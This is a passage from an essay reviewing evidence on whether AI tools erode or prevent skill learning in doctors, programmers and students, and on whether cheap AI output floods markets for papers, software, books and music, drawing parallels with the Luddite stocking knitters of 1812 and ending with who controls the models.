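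The evidence on never-skilling (failing to learn a skill) is much better than the evidence on skill loss, partly because never-skilling can be studied more quickly. To detect skill loss, researchers have to measure how well people work without the tool both before and after they get used to it, which can take months or years. An experiment on never-skilling can take an hour. Some learners use the tool, others don't, and then everyone takes a test without it.

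### Doctors in Poland and Norway

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for growths. Some of these growths, called adenomas, can turn into cancer. In late 2021 four Polish centres introduced AI software that marks suspected growths on the video. The software recognises images and is not a language model.

*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) summarises a study by Budzyń and colleagues that compared colonoscopies performed without AI software before and after the software was introduced. Doctors found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations in the three months before its introduction, and in 22.4 per cent of 648 in the three months after. All 19 doctors were experienced, each having performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

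The study was observational, so something else may have changed at the same time. More of the later patients were men, which should have raised the detection rate because men have more adenomas. Workload is a more serious possibility. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), points out that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the software arrived. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully. Zhou notes that the study did not report how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which would have helped to check this.

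A Norwegian trial found no such decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports on 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 doctors before they had similar software, while they used it, and after they stopped using it. The table shows how often the doctors found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more.

| | Before | With the software | Afterwards |
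|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors had neither gained nor lost any measurable skill once Pedersen and colleagues allowed for differences between them. Their average in the last phase suggested that they had kept part of their improvement, but it came mostly from doctors who had always found more growths. The three who had found growths least often at the start performed 25 or fewer examinations each in that phase.

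Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two results differ because the Polish doctors were still using the software on other patients. Someone used to seeing growths marked on the screen may search less actively when the marks are absent, then start searching actively again once the software is permanently removed. In that case, the Polish doctors had become less attentive without losing the underlying skill. But the Norwegian trial could also have missed a real loss of skill, because it did not count growths under 5 millimetres, which are easy to overlook, and had little data on those three doctors after they stopped using the software.

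*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) concluded that nobody had yet established how large or lasting such effects are. The review assessed the Polish study but not the Norwegian one, whose results make a lasting loss look less likely.

### Can a chatbot weaken a skill in fifteen minutes?

Evidence of this kind is scarce for writers, programmers and translators, but the customer-support study described earlier offers one clue. When the AI assistant broke down, agents who had been using it still handled chats faster than they had before they got it, so they had apparently learned something.

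*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments that tested American adults on fractions. In the better one, 585 people solved three easy problems alone and then worked on 11 more. For those 11, about half could use an assistant based on GPT-5, which already had the answers. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set three final problems. People who had used it solved 71 per cent of these, and the others solved 77 per cent. A similar experiment on reading comprehension also found that people performed worse after AI help.

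The result depended on what people had asked the assistant for. The 61 per cent who said they had mainly asked for answers later solved 65 per cent of the problems, while those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76 per cent, about the same as people who never had the assistant. The groups had done equally well on the easy problems at the start, but people chose for themselves how to use the assistant, and those who asked for answers may have been less interested in the task.

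A quarter of an hour is too short for people to forget how to add fractions. The people without the assistant had just practised on 11 problems, and many of those with it had not. People who asked the assistant for answers also gave up more often, skipping 13 per cent of the final problems, compared with 7 per cent for people who never had it. Skipping did not reduce their pay, because they were not paid for correct answers. The experiment therefore shows that people missed some practice and made less effort, which might lead to skill loss if it went on for years.

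### Programmers learning a new library

The clearest experiment on whether people who use AI at work fail to learn new skills is Shen and Tamkin's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). The 52 participants were all programmers, and 29 had at least seven years' experience. None had used Trio, a library (a collection of ready-made code) for writing programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with it. Half could use a GPT-4o-based assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

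The programmers with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, a gap of about 15 percentage points. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports a gap of 17, with averages of 50 per cent with the assistant and 67 per cent without it. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code. Programmers without the assistant had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them, which probably taught them more.

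The programmers who used AI finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could be due to chance. They saved little time because some of them spent several minutes composing their questions. However, four programmers without AI ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with AI finished it.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the programmers with AI into six groups.

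| What they did | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had AI write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Relied on AI to find and fix faults | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
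| Had AI write the code, then questioned it until they understood | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The groups are tiny, and stronger programmers may simply have asked better questions. The two people with the highest average score had also let AI write the code, so writing it by hand may matter less than working out why it is correct. Most of the others who kept learning did only about as well as programmers without AI.

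Participants took the quiz right after the tasks, so it did not measure what they remembered a month later. The experiment also did not test whether people without any training can learn to program, since most participants had years of experience.

### School mathematics

School pupils are closer to true beginners. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with nearly a thousand high school pupils in Turkey (KQED, *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*). One group practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, another with a GPT-4 tutor that gave hints and withheld the answer, and a third without AI. All the pupils later took an exam without AI.

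During practice, pupils with the ordinary chatbot got grades 48 per cent higher than pupils without AI, but in the exam, which they took unaided, their grades were 17 per cent lower. Pupils with the tutoring version got grades 127 per cent higher during practice, but did about as well in the exam as pupils without AI. The tutoring version's instructions thus prevented most of the harm but did not improve unaided work. For both groups, practice grades were a poor guide to what pupils had learned.

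Many learners use AI to get answers rather than as a tutor. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) cites a survey of university science and engineering students in which 54 per cent used AI to support their own reasoning and 46 per cent used it as a shortcut to answers. The students were describing their own behaviour, so the true share taking shortcuts may well be higher.

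### Competitive programmers over several years

All these experiments were short. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Yao could not see who used AI, so the study looked for signs of it in practice records, such as more problems solved at the first attempt and fewer quick corrections.

After ChatGPT's release, ordinary users improved more slowly if their practice showed these signs more strongly. Users one standard deviation higher on this measure gained about 18 fewer rating points, or 6 per cent of the average gain. There was no clear link among users who had reached elite contests that ban AI. Among recent entrants to one of these contests, those whose practice had shifted most towards the AI pattern scored somewhat higher.

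Yao argues that the qualifying rounds, which also ban AI, kept out people who had used it to solve their practice problems. This is plausible, but programmers also solve more problems at the first attempt as they improve. The shift in practice also did not clearly coincide with the release of any AI tool. The records are consistent with the experiments but add little evidence that AI was responsible.

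### Surveys and brain activity

Surveys are weaker evidence. *The AI Deskilling Paradox*, in Communications of the ACM, describes a 2025 survey by Hank Lee of Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft Research in which office workers said generative AI made tasks feel mentally easier. A task can feel easier because the tool is useful, and the survey did not test what the workers could still do without it.

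People are also poor judges of their own work. Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, surveyed between 21 and 36 students and staff at a German university three times over six months. On the hardest problems, only 47.8 per cent of answers were correct, while people's confidence was about 35 percentage points higher. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show that AI made them overconfident, but it is a good reason not to rely on people's reports of their own skills.

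Another much-discussed study from 2025 measured electrical activity in people's brains while they wrote essays, and found the least engagement among those using ChatGPT. Liu and colleagues count it among the studies with small samples. Even a large study of this kind would mainly confirm that people think less about an essay when AI is writing it. To find out whether using AI had made them worse writers, researchers would need to compare essays they wrote without it before and after a long period of use.

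### When practice with AI improves unaided skill

AI can also teach. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, Pardos and Bhandari (2024) gave 274 people problems in algebra or statistics, with help written by ChatGPT, help written by human tutors, or no help. People with ChatGPT's help learned significantly more than those with none, and about as much as those with the tutors' help. Kestin and colleagues found that students in a university physics course learned more from a specially designed AI tutor than from active learning in class.

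*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes a trial by Google and Eedi, a mathematics learning platform, with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five British schools. When pupils got a question wrong, they received a written hint, a chat with a human tutor, or a chat in which Google's model drafted the messages and a human tutor approved or changed them. Pupils then answered the first question on the next topic by themselves. They got it right 66.2 per cent of the time after chatting with the model, compared with 60.7 per cent after chatting with a human tutor and 56.2 per cent after a hint.

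The advantage over human tutors could be due to chance, but the advantage over written hints is much more certain. Tutors sent about three quarters of the model's messages with little or no change, so most of the benefit came from the model. But they also stepped in when its questions began to frustrate a pupil, and an unsupervised chatbot might not have detected that frustration.

Chess players have practised against computers for decades. A study by Gaessler and Piezunka, which Yao discusses, found that training with chess computers raised players' ratings by roughly 11 points a year. Weaker players gained most, while the ratings of players at world-champion level stayed flat. Players still had to think about every move, because the computer only replaced their opponent, and they could not use it in tournaments. A coding assistant can write a whole program without the user having to think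 through any of it.

People with the same tool can use it differently. The patent-law experiment described earlier found no average gain in unaided skill among junior lawyers, but Yao reports that those who had used AI were more likely to score either well or poorly than those who had worked without it. The researchers think some juniors had learned faster with the assistant and others had relied on it instead of thinking for themselves. The test included so few juniors that this evidence is only suggestive, but it matches the way programmers' scores varied in Shen and Tamkin's experiment.

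### If juniors' tasks disappear, who becomes senior?

Even if language models are good tutors, they don't help people who are never hired. Employers have cut back on hiring beginners in occupations exposed to language models, and today's senior staff learned much of their judgement by doing beginners' work. If every firm waits for another to train people, there may be too few experts in ten or fifteen years.

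The reason is partly financial. Suppose a firm pays a trainee £25,000 a year for work that would otherwise cost it £20,000. Training then costs the firm £5,000 a year, which it may recover if the trainee stays. If a model can do the same work for £2,000, employing the trainee costs £23,000 more than using the model. The trainee may also leave for a competitor that paid nothing for the training, so the firm has good reason to hire experienced people instead.

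Apprenticeship once dealt with both sides of this problem. Many apprentices needed less than the full seven years to learn the trade, so a master got several years of cheap skilled work in return for his teaching. The long term also limited newcomers, which supported the wages of men who had finished it. When the knitters' committee planned a test case against colting in 1812, it was defending a training system as well as a restriction on competitors.

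A modern firm could not simply copy this arrangement. The master gained from a longer term because he needed the apprentice's labour, but an employer who can get the same work from a model would gain little from one. Someone else, such as the state, employers acting together, or the trainees themselves, would have to pay for the training.

A fixed term of training also does not guarantee that trainees learn. Surgical robots let an expert surgeon control the whole procedure from a console, so the surgeon needed less help from trainees. Trainees still had to complete their years of training but had fewer chances to operate. According to research by Matt Beane that Yao describes, the approved ways of learning surgery stopped working, and some trainees had to find their own.

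An exam without AI would test the skill directly. Yao cites an MIT committee that suggested letting students use AI freely on assignments if the course's main assessment bans it. Such an assessment would give students a reason to practise, and employers could use similar tests when hiring. But these tests would not pay for the practice or create junior posts.

The shortage of experts may never happen. If experienced programmers became scarce, their pay would rise and firms would have more reason to train people, although recruits would take years to become useful. Models may also become able to do senior work before anyone who started training today would be ready for it. Employers would then lose little by having trained nobody. But a firm that counts on this and is wrong cannot produce an engineer with ten years' experience at short notice, and in medicine much of the harm would fall on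 patients.

### When losing a skill is harmless

Few people miss long division, because calculators are cheap, almost always available, and practically never wrong if the user presses the right keys. The user still has to know which calculation to do and notice when a misplaced decimal point has made the answer ten times too large. The ability to estimate is therefore much more useful to keep than the ability to divide 4,872 by 37 on paper. Kevin Crowston, whose work on deskilling is discussed above, told Communications of the ACM that people should keep certain skills whatever the technology, including the ability to verify a calculation.

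Never learning a skill can do harm even where losing it would not. An adult who forgets how to calculate with fractions usually remembers what a fraction is, but a child who has only ever asked for answers may never learn what one is. Liu and colleagues chose fractions for their study partly because children who struggle with them tend to have trouble with later mathematics.

Colonoscopy is a harder case. If the software is always on, patients should care about how many growths the doctor finds with it. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7 per cent of examinations with such software and 36.7 per cent without. That gain is larger than the loss in the Polish study, so patients could be better off even if doctors' unaided skill had declined. However, Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some of the doctors in those trials may have done worse without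 the software because they had become used to it, which would make the software look better than it is.

If a language model fails, its users will find it harder to do without than a calculator, because it does many different things. Its mistakes are also harder to spot than a calculator's. Yao cites an experiment in which consultants using GPT-4 on a problem beyond its abilities were 19 per cent less likely to reach the right answer than those working alone. Newer models make fewer such mistakes, but a user who has stopped checking is less likely to catch those that remain.

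A skilled person does not always improve on the model. In a randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, doctors diagnosing written cases scored 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. The doctors evidently failed to use much of the help the model could have given them. If this were also true with real patients, preserving doctors' unaided diagnostic skill would be a poor safeguard unless they also learned when to accept the model's answer.

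In programming, knowing the commands of a library such as Trio is much like knowing long division. A programmer who forgets them can look them up or ask a model, and may never need them again. Recognising that a program is wrong even though it runs is more like estimation, and is close to the skill that suffered most in Shen and Tamkin's experiment. A programmer who can't recognise this has to trust the model, which is reasonable only where automated tests or another person would catch a serious mistake.

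## Does cheap output in large volume drive out good work?

A programmer who can't recognise bad code has to take it on trust, like a shopper in 1812 who couldn't tell a cut-up stocking from one knitted to shape. The knitters thought that selling cut-up stockings to such shoppers was also ruining honest makers. In the address that Luddite Bicentenary prints, their delegates said that fraud by "disreputable Manufacturers" had almost destroyed the reputation of several branches of the trade with buyers.

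### Stockings as lemons

George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) gave the standard economic account of how bad products can drive out good ones. In his example, the owner of a used car knows whether it is a bad one, or "lemon", but buyers don't, so they offer what an average car is worth. That is too little for the owner of a good car, who keeps it. The average car on sale is then worse, so buyers offer less, and more owners decide not to sell.

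The same thing can happen with stockings. In an invented example, a proper pair costs 30 pence (30d) to make and is worth 36d to a buyer, while a cut-up pair costs 12d to make and is worth 16d. If buyers can't tell them apart, every pair sells for the average value of the stockings on sale.

| Share of proper stockings | Price of any pair | Profit on a proper pair | Profit on a cut-up pair |
|---|---|---|---|
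| Nearly all | 36d | 6d | 24d |
| 80% | 32d | 2d | 20d |
| 70% | 30d | 0 | 18d |
| 50% | 26d | Loss of 4d | 14d |
| None | 16d | – | 4d |

Cut-ups always earn more than proper stockings, so hosiers keep switching to them. Once proper stockings fall below 70 per cent of the total, they sell at a loss and hosiers stop making them. Buyers who would pay 36d for a pair that costs 30d to make can no longer get one. The hosiers who make cut-ups also end up worse off, because they made a profit of 24d a pair when few others did the same and now make 4d. The knitters therefore had reason to describe cut-ups as a danger to the whole trade.

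The argument fails if buyers can judge quality, because they then pay up to 36d for proper stockings and 16d for cut-ups, and both kinds stay on sale. It also fails if buyers care little about the difference. If a cut-up pair were worth 34d to them, they would knowingly buy it at 16d rather than a proper pair at 30d. Proper knitters would still lose their work, but nobody would have deceived the buyers, and a quality stamp would not save the knitters.

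Buyers who can't judge goods before buying them may still learn from the purchase. If a hosier puts his name on stockings that fall apart, his customers can go elsewhere next time. Akerlof discussed brand names, guarantees and licences as ways of keeping such markets going.

Very cheap writing causes a further problem, because judging it takes time. Suppose a reader needs six minutes to decide whether an article is good. If one article in ten is good, finding one takes an hour on average. If one in fifty is good, it takes five hours, and the reader may give up even though they can judge quality well.

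### Ruskin and Morris on makers and taste

John Ruskin, the Victorian art critic, would have objected to mass production even if every buyer had known what he was getting. In "The Nature of Gothic", a chapter of *The Stones of Venice* (1853), he argued that the demand for smooth, identical goods turned the people who made them into tools. Adam Smith had admired the pin factory for its division of labour, but Ruskin thought it divided the men themselves, leaving none with enough intelligence to make a whole pin. He also described glass bead workers, who sat all day chopping glass rods into pieces with hands that never stopped vibrating, a job that needed no thought.

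Ruskin put much of the responsibility on customers. He told them not to buy unnecessary things whose making left no room for invention, and not to demand an exact finish for its own sake. He preferred rough work if it showed that the maker had been thinking.

William Morris, the designer and socialist, admired the chapter so much that he printed it at his own press in 1892. In his lecture *Useful Work versus Useless Toil* (1884), he said that workers were too poor to buy well-made things and had to put up with makeshifts, which other workers wasted their lives producing. Morris would have kept machines to do the drudgery. But his own firm's handmade furniture and fabrics were far too expensive for most working people, and he reportedly complained of spending his life serving the luxury of the rich.

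Ruskin's objection applies awkwardly to language models, because no person does the equivalent of chopping glass rods. It applies better to the freelancers described earlier, who now spend their time correcting machine drafts. Morris's worry about taste is harder to test. General readers in Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment hardly minded machine-like prose, but that doesn't show that cheap writing had lowered their standards, because they may never have shared the trained writers' tastes.

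### Scientific papers

The clearest sign of strain comes from arXiv, a free website where scientists post papers, usually before a journal has reviewed them. Volunteer moderators check that each paper meets a basic standard. The site received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), a post on the site's blog announcing a new limit, reports that the September 2026 submissions also led to almost 9,000 requests for help from staff and moderators.

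Since 1 October 2026, the site has limited each person to two submissions per calendar month and three papers under consideration at once. Before AI, few people could write papers fast enough to need a limit, and moderators dealt with the exceptions. Boboris calls the new rule a stopgap while the site works out what authors with advanced AI tools should be allowed to do.

Gault (2026) quotes Thomas Dietterich, who chairs the site's editorial advisory council, as saying that a fairly small proportion of authors submit many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate share of moderators' time. This can leave good papers waiting for days or weeks. The problem differs from the one in Akerlof's market, since scientists don't sell these papers and moderators can recognise the bad ones.

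The totals don't show how many of the extra papers were bad, because researchers also use AI to analyse data, write code and design experiments. But Gault reports that the site has received more thin papers, more single studies split into several papers, and more dense papers written by AI.

Submissions still rose in October, the limit's first month, to a record 42,152, according to *Times Higher Education*'s "Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap" (2026). But October is a day longer than September, and submissions per day rose by only about 1 per cent. They had grown by an average of almost 3 per cent a month over the previous two years, so the limit may have slowed the growth, but one month is too short to tell. The limit is also easy to get round. The astrophysics blogger telescoper (2026) points out that it applies to the person who submits a paper, so large groups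 can take turns.

Avasthi (2026), a scientist who supports open publishing, objects that volunteers' spare time now determines how much science enters the record. She argues that a researcher with AI tools and an automated laboratory can get from a question to a result in days, and that this is still human science, because people choose the questions and judge the results. Even rejected papers count towards the limit. Her complaint is fair to the extent that the rule restricts a productive scientist as much as a careless one. She accepts that the volunteers were under heavy pressure, though, and until the site has another way to check papers, it probably needs some kind of limit. (She drafted the post with Claude, and says so at the top.)

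Authors also risk a year's suspension from the site if a paper contains unchecked output from a language model, such as references to papers that don't exist (CERN Courier, 2026). This rule should catch authors who did not read what they submitted, but a dull paper with correct references would pass.

Moderators and editors also have a harder job because good writing is a less reliable sign of good work than it used to be. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2.1 million papers posted on three such sites between January 2018 and June 2024. The researchers used software to detect abstracts probably written with a language model's help. They then compared scientists' output before and after their first such paper with the output of similar scientists who showed no sign of using a model.

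Output rose by 36 per cent on arXiv, 53 per cent on bioRxiv, which covers biology, and 60 per cent on SSRN, which covers mainly social science and law. The team then scored the complexity of the writing from the length of sentences and words. More complex writing went with a better chance of publication in a journal or at a conference for papers written without AI, but a worse chance for papers written with it. The same reversal appeared in reviewers' scores for 7,243 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference.

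In Akerlof's terms, editors had been using a rough sign of quality that was hard to fake until language models made it easy. Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors will now rely more on an author's reputation or university, which would hurt unknown researchers with good results. A well-known hosier would have had the same advantage over a newcomer once buyers stopped trusting stockings in general.

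The study can't prove that language models caused the extra output, since scientists who were already about to write more may have started using the models at that point. Its software analyzed only abstracts and would have missed AI-generated text that authors had heavily edited. The papers were written before today's much stronger models, so the output gains could now be larger. The link between elaborate prose and weak research may also have changed, if good researchers now use AI as much as poor ones do.

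### Software

A software company should be better at resisting bad goods, because it has to keep working with its own code. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a firm whose chief technology officer set engineers a target in June 2025 of using AI to double the number of pull requests (proposed sets of code changes) they got accepted each month. The firm paid for AI coding tools and did not limit their use.

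The firm reached the target after ten months. The average active developer made 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. He and his colleagues estimate that AI accounts for between a 1.5-fold increase and the full doubling. The typical pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so the increase did not come from developers splitting their work into smaller pieces.

Code review changed more than code writing did. The number of pull requests roughly tripled, while the number of reviewers grew by only half.

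| Share of pull requests | Before | By the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a written comment from a person | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by AI | 19% | 84% |

Even so, developers did not have to undo a larger share of the changes afterwards. This is some evidence against the mass-production argument, but not strong, because developers usually undo a change when it breaks something. Clumsy code that still works can stay in a program for years and make every later change slower. He and colleagues also warn that the firm was unusually well suited to AI, with many new projects and a generous budget, so other firms may gain less.

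Much of the extra code written with AI tools never becomes extra software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, as they adopted successive generations of these tools. With all the tools combined, developers saved 180 per cent more changes to their code, but worked on only 50 per cent more projects and published only 30 per cent more releases, the finished versions that people can install.

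Demirer and colleagues explain the gap between code and releases by the human work that comes between them, such as reviewing and testing. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily AI output can stand in for that work, is 0.25. A value of zero would mean that the two are needed in fixed proportions, and a value above one that each can readily replace the other. It is as if a stocking workshop had bought a machine that cut cloth eight times as fast but still had the same number of people sewing the seams. The newer agents also help with later stages, so the gap could narrow.

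Since mid-2025, the number of new apps has risen sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store and slightly in Google Play. Yet total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase, and a larger share of them failed to attract even a modest audience. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the additional apps are poor or people haven't found them.

If users ignore poor apps, good developers lose little except some visibility. They may even benefit from the bottleneck, which makes the later stages of the work more valuable. Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity* reports Demirer's suggestion to move people into releasing, maintaining and updating software.

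### Books, pictures and music

Books are closer to stockings, because most buyers pay before they have read much. The number of new e-books on Amazon rose from about 120,000 a month in late 2022 to 300,000 in late 2025, according to NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market*. Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) report in *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* that over half of the books released in 2025 contained AI-written text.

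The average new book got worse by every measure in the study, with fewer ratings, weaker sales and fewer stars. But more books found a modest readership, and authors who had been publishing before language models kept releasing about as many books without AI as before, while adding others made with AI. Differences between authors explained most of the gap in readership between AI books and the rest, which suggests that many newcomers with little to offer had entered the market.

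This differs from the stocking example, where proper makers stopped production. Book buyers have more information than stocking buyers did, including reviews, free samples and the author's name. Reimers and Waldfogel's result is less reassuring about income, because an author can release as many books as before and earn less from each.

Some evidence suggests that AI books take sales. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) examined the full text of 14,419 self-published genre novels sold on Amazon between 2023 and 2026. Novels in which more than a quarter of the text appeared to be AI-written made up a smaller share of sales than of titles, so readers seem to have avoided many of them. Even so, some sold well enough to matter commercially. Buyers were not told whether any of the books contained AI writing.

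Stock photography shows that human work can lose sales even when no one is deceived about quality. Demirer and colleagues cite a study by Goldberg and Lam of a stock image marketplace, where generated pictures greatly increased the supply and crowded out established sellers. A designer who needs a picture of a beach can look at the picture before paying. If a generated one will do, the photographer loses the sale, as a stocking-maker does when customers don't mind cut-ups.

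In music, the main threat may come from uploads that hardly anyone listens to. The French streaming service Deezer said in January 2026 that it received about 60,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, or 39 per cent of its new music. A few months earlier, it had said that such tracks made up about 0.5 per cent of plays. It judged that up to 85 per cent of plays of AI-generated tracks in 2025 were fraudulent.

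In a typical fraud, someone uploads thousands of tracks and has computers play them repeatedly. Many streaming services divide a pool of subscription money according to plays, so every fake play takes a little money from real musicians unless the service detects it. Having many tracks helps, because a few plays of each attract less attention than a million plays of one. The fraud doesn't require any listener to mistake the generated music for good music. The knitters faced no equivalent, since a hosier earned nothing from a cut-up until someone bought it. Deezer has a reason to stress the problem because it offers its detection software to other companies, but it also loses money if it pays for fake plays.

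### Who gains from cheap goods

The delegates of 1812 wanted Parliament to ban several cheap kinds of net, and said little about the people who bought them. In the earlier example, a family with 16d to spend could buy a pair of cut-ups or go without new stockings. Banning cut-ups would have protected buyers who wanted proper stockings and were being tricked, but it would have harmed those who knew what they were buying and could afford nothing else.

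Cheap goods did not destroy the stocking trade either. The number of frames grew by nearly two thirds between 1812 and 1844, and by then some workers on cut-ups earned more than those who made basic stockings. For at least a generation, this counts against the delegates' prediction that the trade would go to foreigners because of cut-ups. But most knitters were badly paid in 1844.

AI-assisted writing has helped some people who were previously at a disadvantage. Kusumegi and colleagues found the largest increases in output, up to 89 per cent, among scientists with Asian names at Asian institutions, compared with 24 to 46 per cent among white scientists in English-speaking countries. They guessed people's first language from their names and employers, which is a crude method, but the pattern makes sense if writing in English had been holding good researchers back. A rule that punished prose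 simply for being AI-assisted would hurt those researchers most.

Readers' gains from AI books look smaller. In an earlier version of *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, Reimers and Waldfogel estimated that AI books raised consumer surplus (the difference between what buyers were willing to pay and what they paid) by 7 per cent in 2025. In the revised version, they say only that the gain was modest. Demirer and colleagues found little sign that people were switching to new apps that suited them better.

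Morris would have replied that the poor needed shoddy goods only because they were poor, and that paying workers properly would let them buy better ones. That is a reasonable argument for higher wages but a weaker one for banning cheap stockings in the meantime, and it does not apply well to a free app or a scientist's English.

### The stamp of 1812 and its successors

The delegates' fallback proposal, a quality stamp on machine-made net, met the needs of both kinds of buyer. In Akerlof's terms, the stamp would have given the market two prices instead of one.

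Current labelling rules aim to show when content is AI-generated. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that supply AI generators to put a machine-readable mark in the text, images, sound and video the generators produce. Organisations that use the generators must disclose deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, sound or video. They must also disclose AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

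The EU adopted the Act in 2024 and set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for Article 50. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving generators already on the market another six months to add the machine-readable marks.

These rules are meant mainly to stop people from being deceived about what is real, and much of the market for creative work falls outside them. A novel written by AI needs no visible label, because it does not inform the public about a matter of public interest. Amazon requires authors who use its self-publishing service to tell the company about AI-generated text, but it does not tell buyers.

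Unlike the knitters' stamp, which would have described the quality of the net, an AI label describes how a product was made. A reader who wants an exciting thriller learns only a little from it, since some AI books are enjoyable and many human ones are dull. The label is more useful to someone who shares Ruskin's concern for the maker or wants to support human authors.

Some organisations certify human work instead. The Authors Guild, an American writers' association, introduced a "Human Authored" mark for books in January 2025. It allows minor uses of AI, such as checking spelling. Authors who qualify have a good reason to apply for such a mark, while few authors would volunteer to use an AI label if they expected it to reduce sales. If most human authors used the mark, readers could guess that books without it probably contained AI text.

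These certificates are weak because they depend largely on the author's word. An inspector in 1812 could have counted the stitches in a piece of net, but nobody can establish from a finished novel who wrote it. Detection software missed nearly all the passages generated by Chakrabarty and colleagues' tuned model. If dishonest authors can use the certificates without being caught, the certificates will lose their value, as elaborate prose did for scientific editors.

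### Whether labels change what people pay

Labels change what people say about a work. In experiments that Horton, White and Iyengar published in 2023, people rated pictures lower if they believed AI had made them, even when they could not tell the pictures from human art. In the experiments mentioned earlier, people also paid less for AI-assisted work.

But people don't always act on these opinions. The economist Martin Abel and his colleague Reed Johnson had ChatGPT write a short story, then told some readers it was by AI and others it was by a human. Readers who believed AI had written it judged it more harshly, for example as less authentic. Abel and Johnson stopped the story before the end and asked readers how much of their fee they would give up to see the rest. Both groups offered about the same amount, and they spent about the same time reading.

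The experiment used only one story, and readers had already started it when they had to decide whether to pay. A label might matter more in a shop, where a buyer can pass over a book without opening it. But if most readers behaved like those in the experiment, they would buy books labelled as AI-written anyway, and the label would do little to protect human authors' sales.

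## Who controls the machine, and what have workers won by bargaining over it?

Between 1778 and 1780, rioters in Lancashire broke spinning jennies, machines that spun many threads at once. Hobsbawm notes that they spared jennies with 24 spindles or fewer and destroyed the larger ones, which only factories could use. Ten years earlier, people around Blackburn and Bolton had burned the first jennies, but Griffin says they soon grudgingly accepted the machines as the cotton trade grew.

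The rioters were much less willing to accept factory machinery. When a crowd attacked Richard Arkwright's spinning mill at Birkacre, two of them were shot dead and another drowned. The crowd came back and destroyed the mill.

The rioters spared the small jennies, which Hobsbawm sees as resistance to machines owned by capitalists, though he warns against reading too much into it. They may also have had a simpler motive, since some probably had a small jenny at home. A family that owned one kept the money it earned, while a large jenny earned money for the factory owner, who decided whom to hire.

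### Cheap to use and expensive to build

A language model seems affordable for an individual worker, as a small jenny was. OpenAI charged $20 a month for its first ChatGPT subscription in 2023, less than 1 per cent of the income of a freelancer who earns $3,000 a month. A knitter in 1844 paid a shilling a week for his frame out of earnings of perhaps 7 to 11 shillings. Running many agents at once costs far more, as the rewrite of Bun showed, but most people don't need to do that.

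The knitter also depended on his landlord for work, whereas a freelance writer who pays for Claude sells her articles to somebody else. She is more like the Yorkshire clothier who took his wool to a public mill.

Some developers also let people download their models. Once someone has downloaded a model, nobody can raise its price or take it away. But the full version of DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, needs several hundred gigabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary laptop has. Smaller models run on a laptop but are less capable. Users of downloadable models also depend on some company to keep releasing better ones.

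Almost no one can afford to build a leading model. Stanford's AI Index estimated that the computing used to train GPT-4, a 2023 model, cost about $78 million. A few companies therefore supply the best models, and they can choose their customers. In June 2025, with only a few days' notice, Anthropic cut off most of the direct access to Claude that Windsurf, a maker of coding software, had been buying. OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf, and Anthropic did not want to supply a rival. Windsurf could turn to other models, so competition between suppliers gives customers some protection, but a business built around one model is still vulnerable.

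### Helped by a machine or made to serve it

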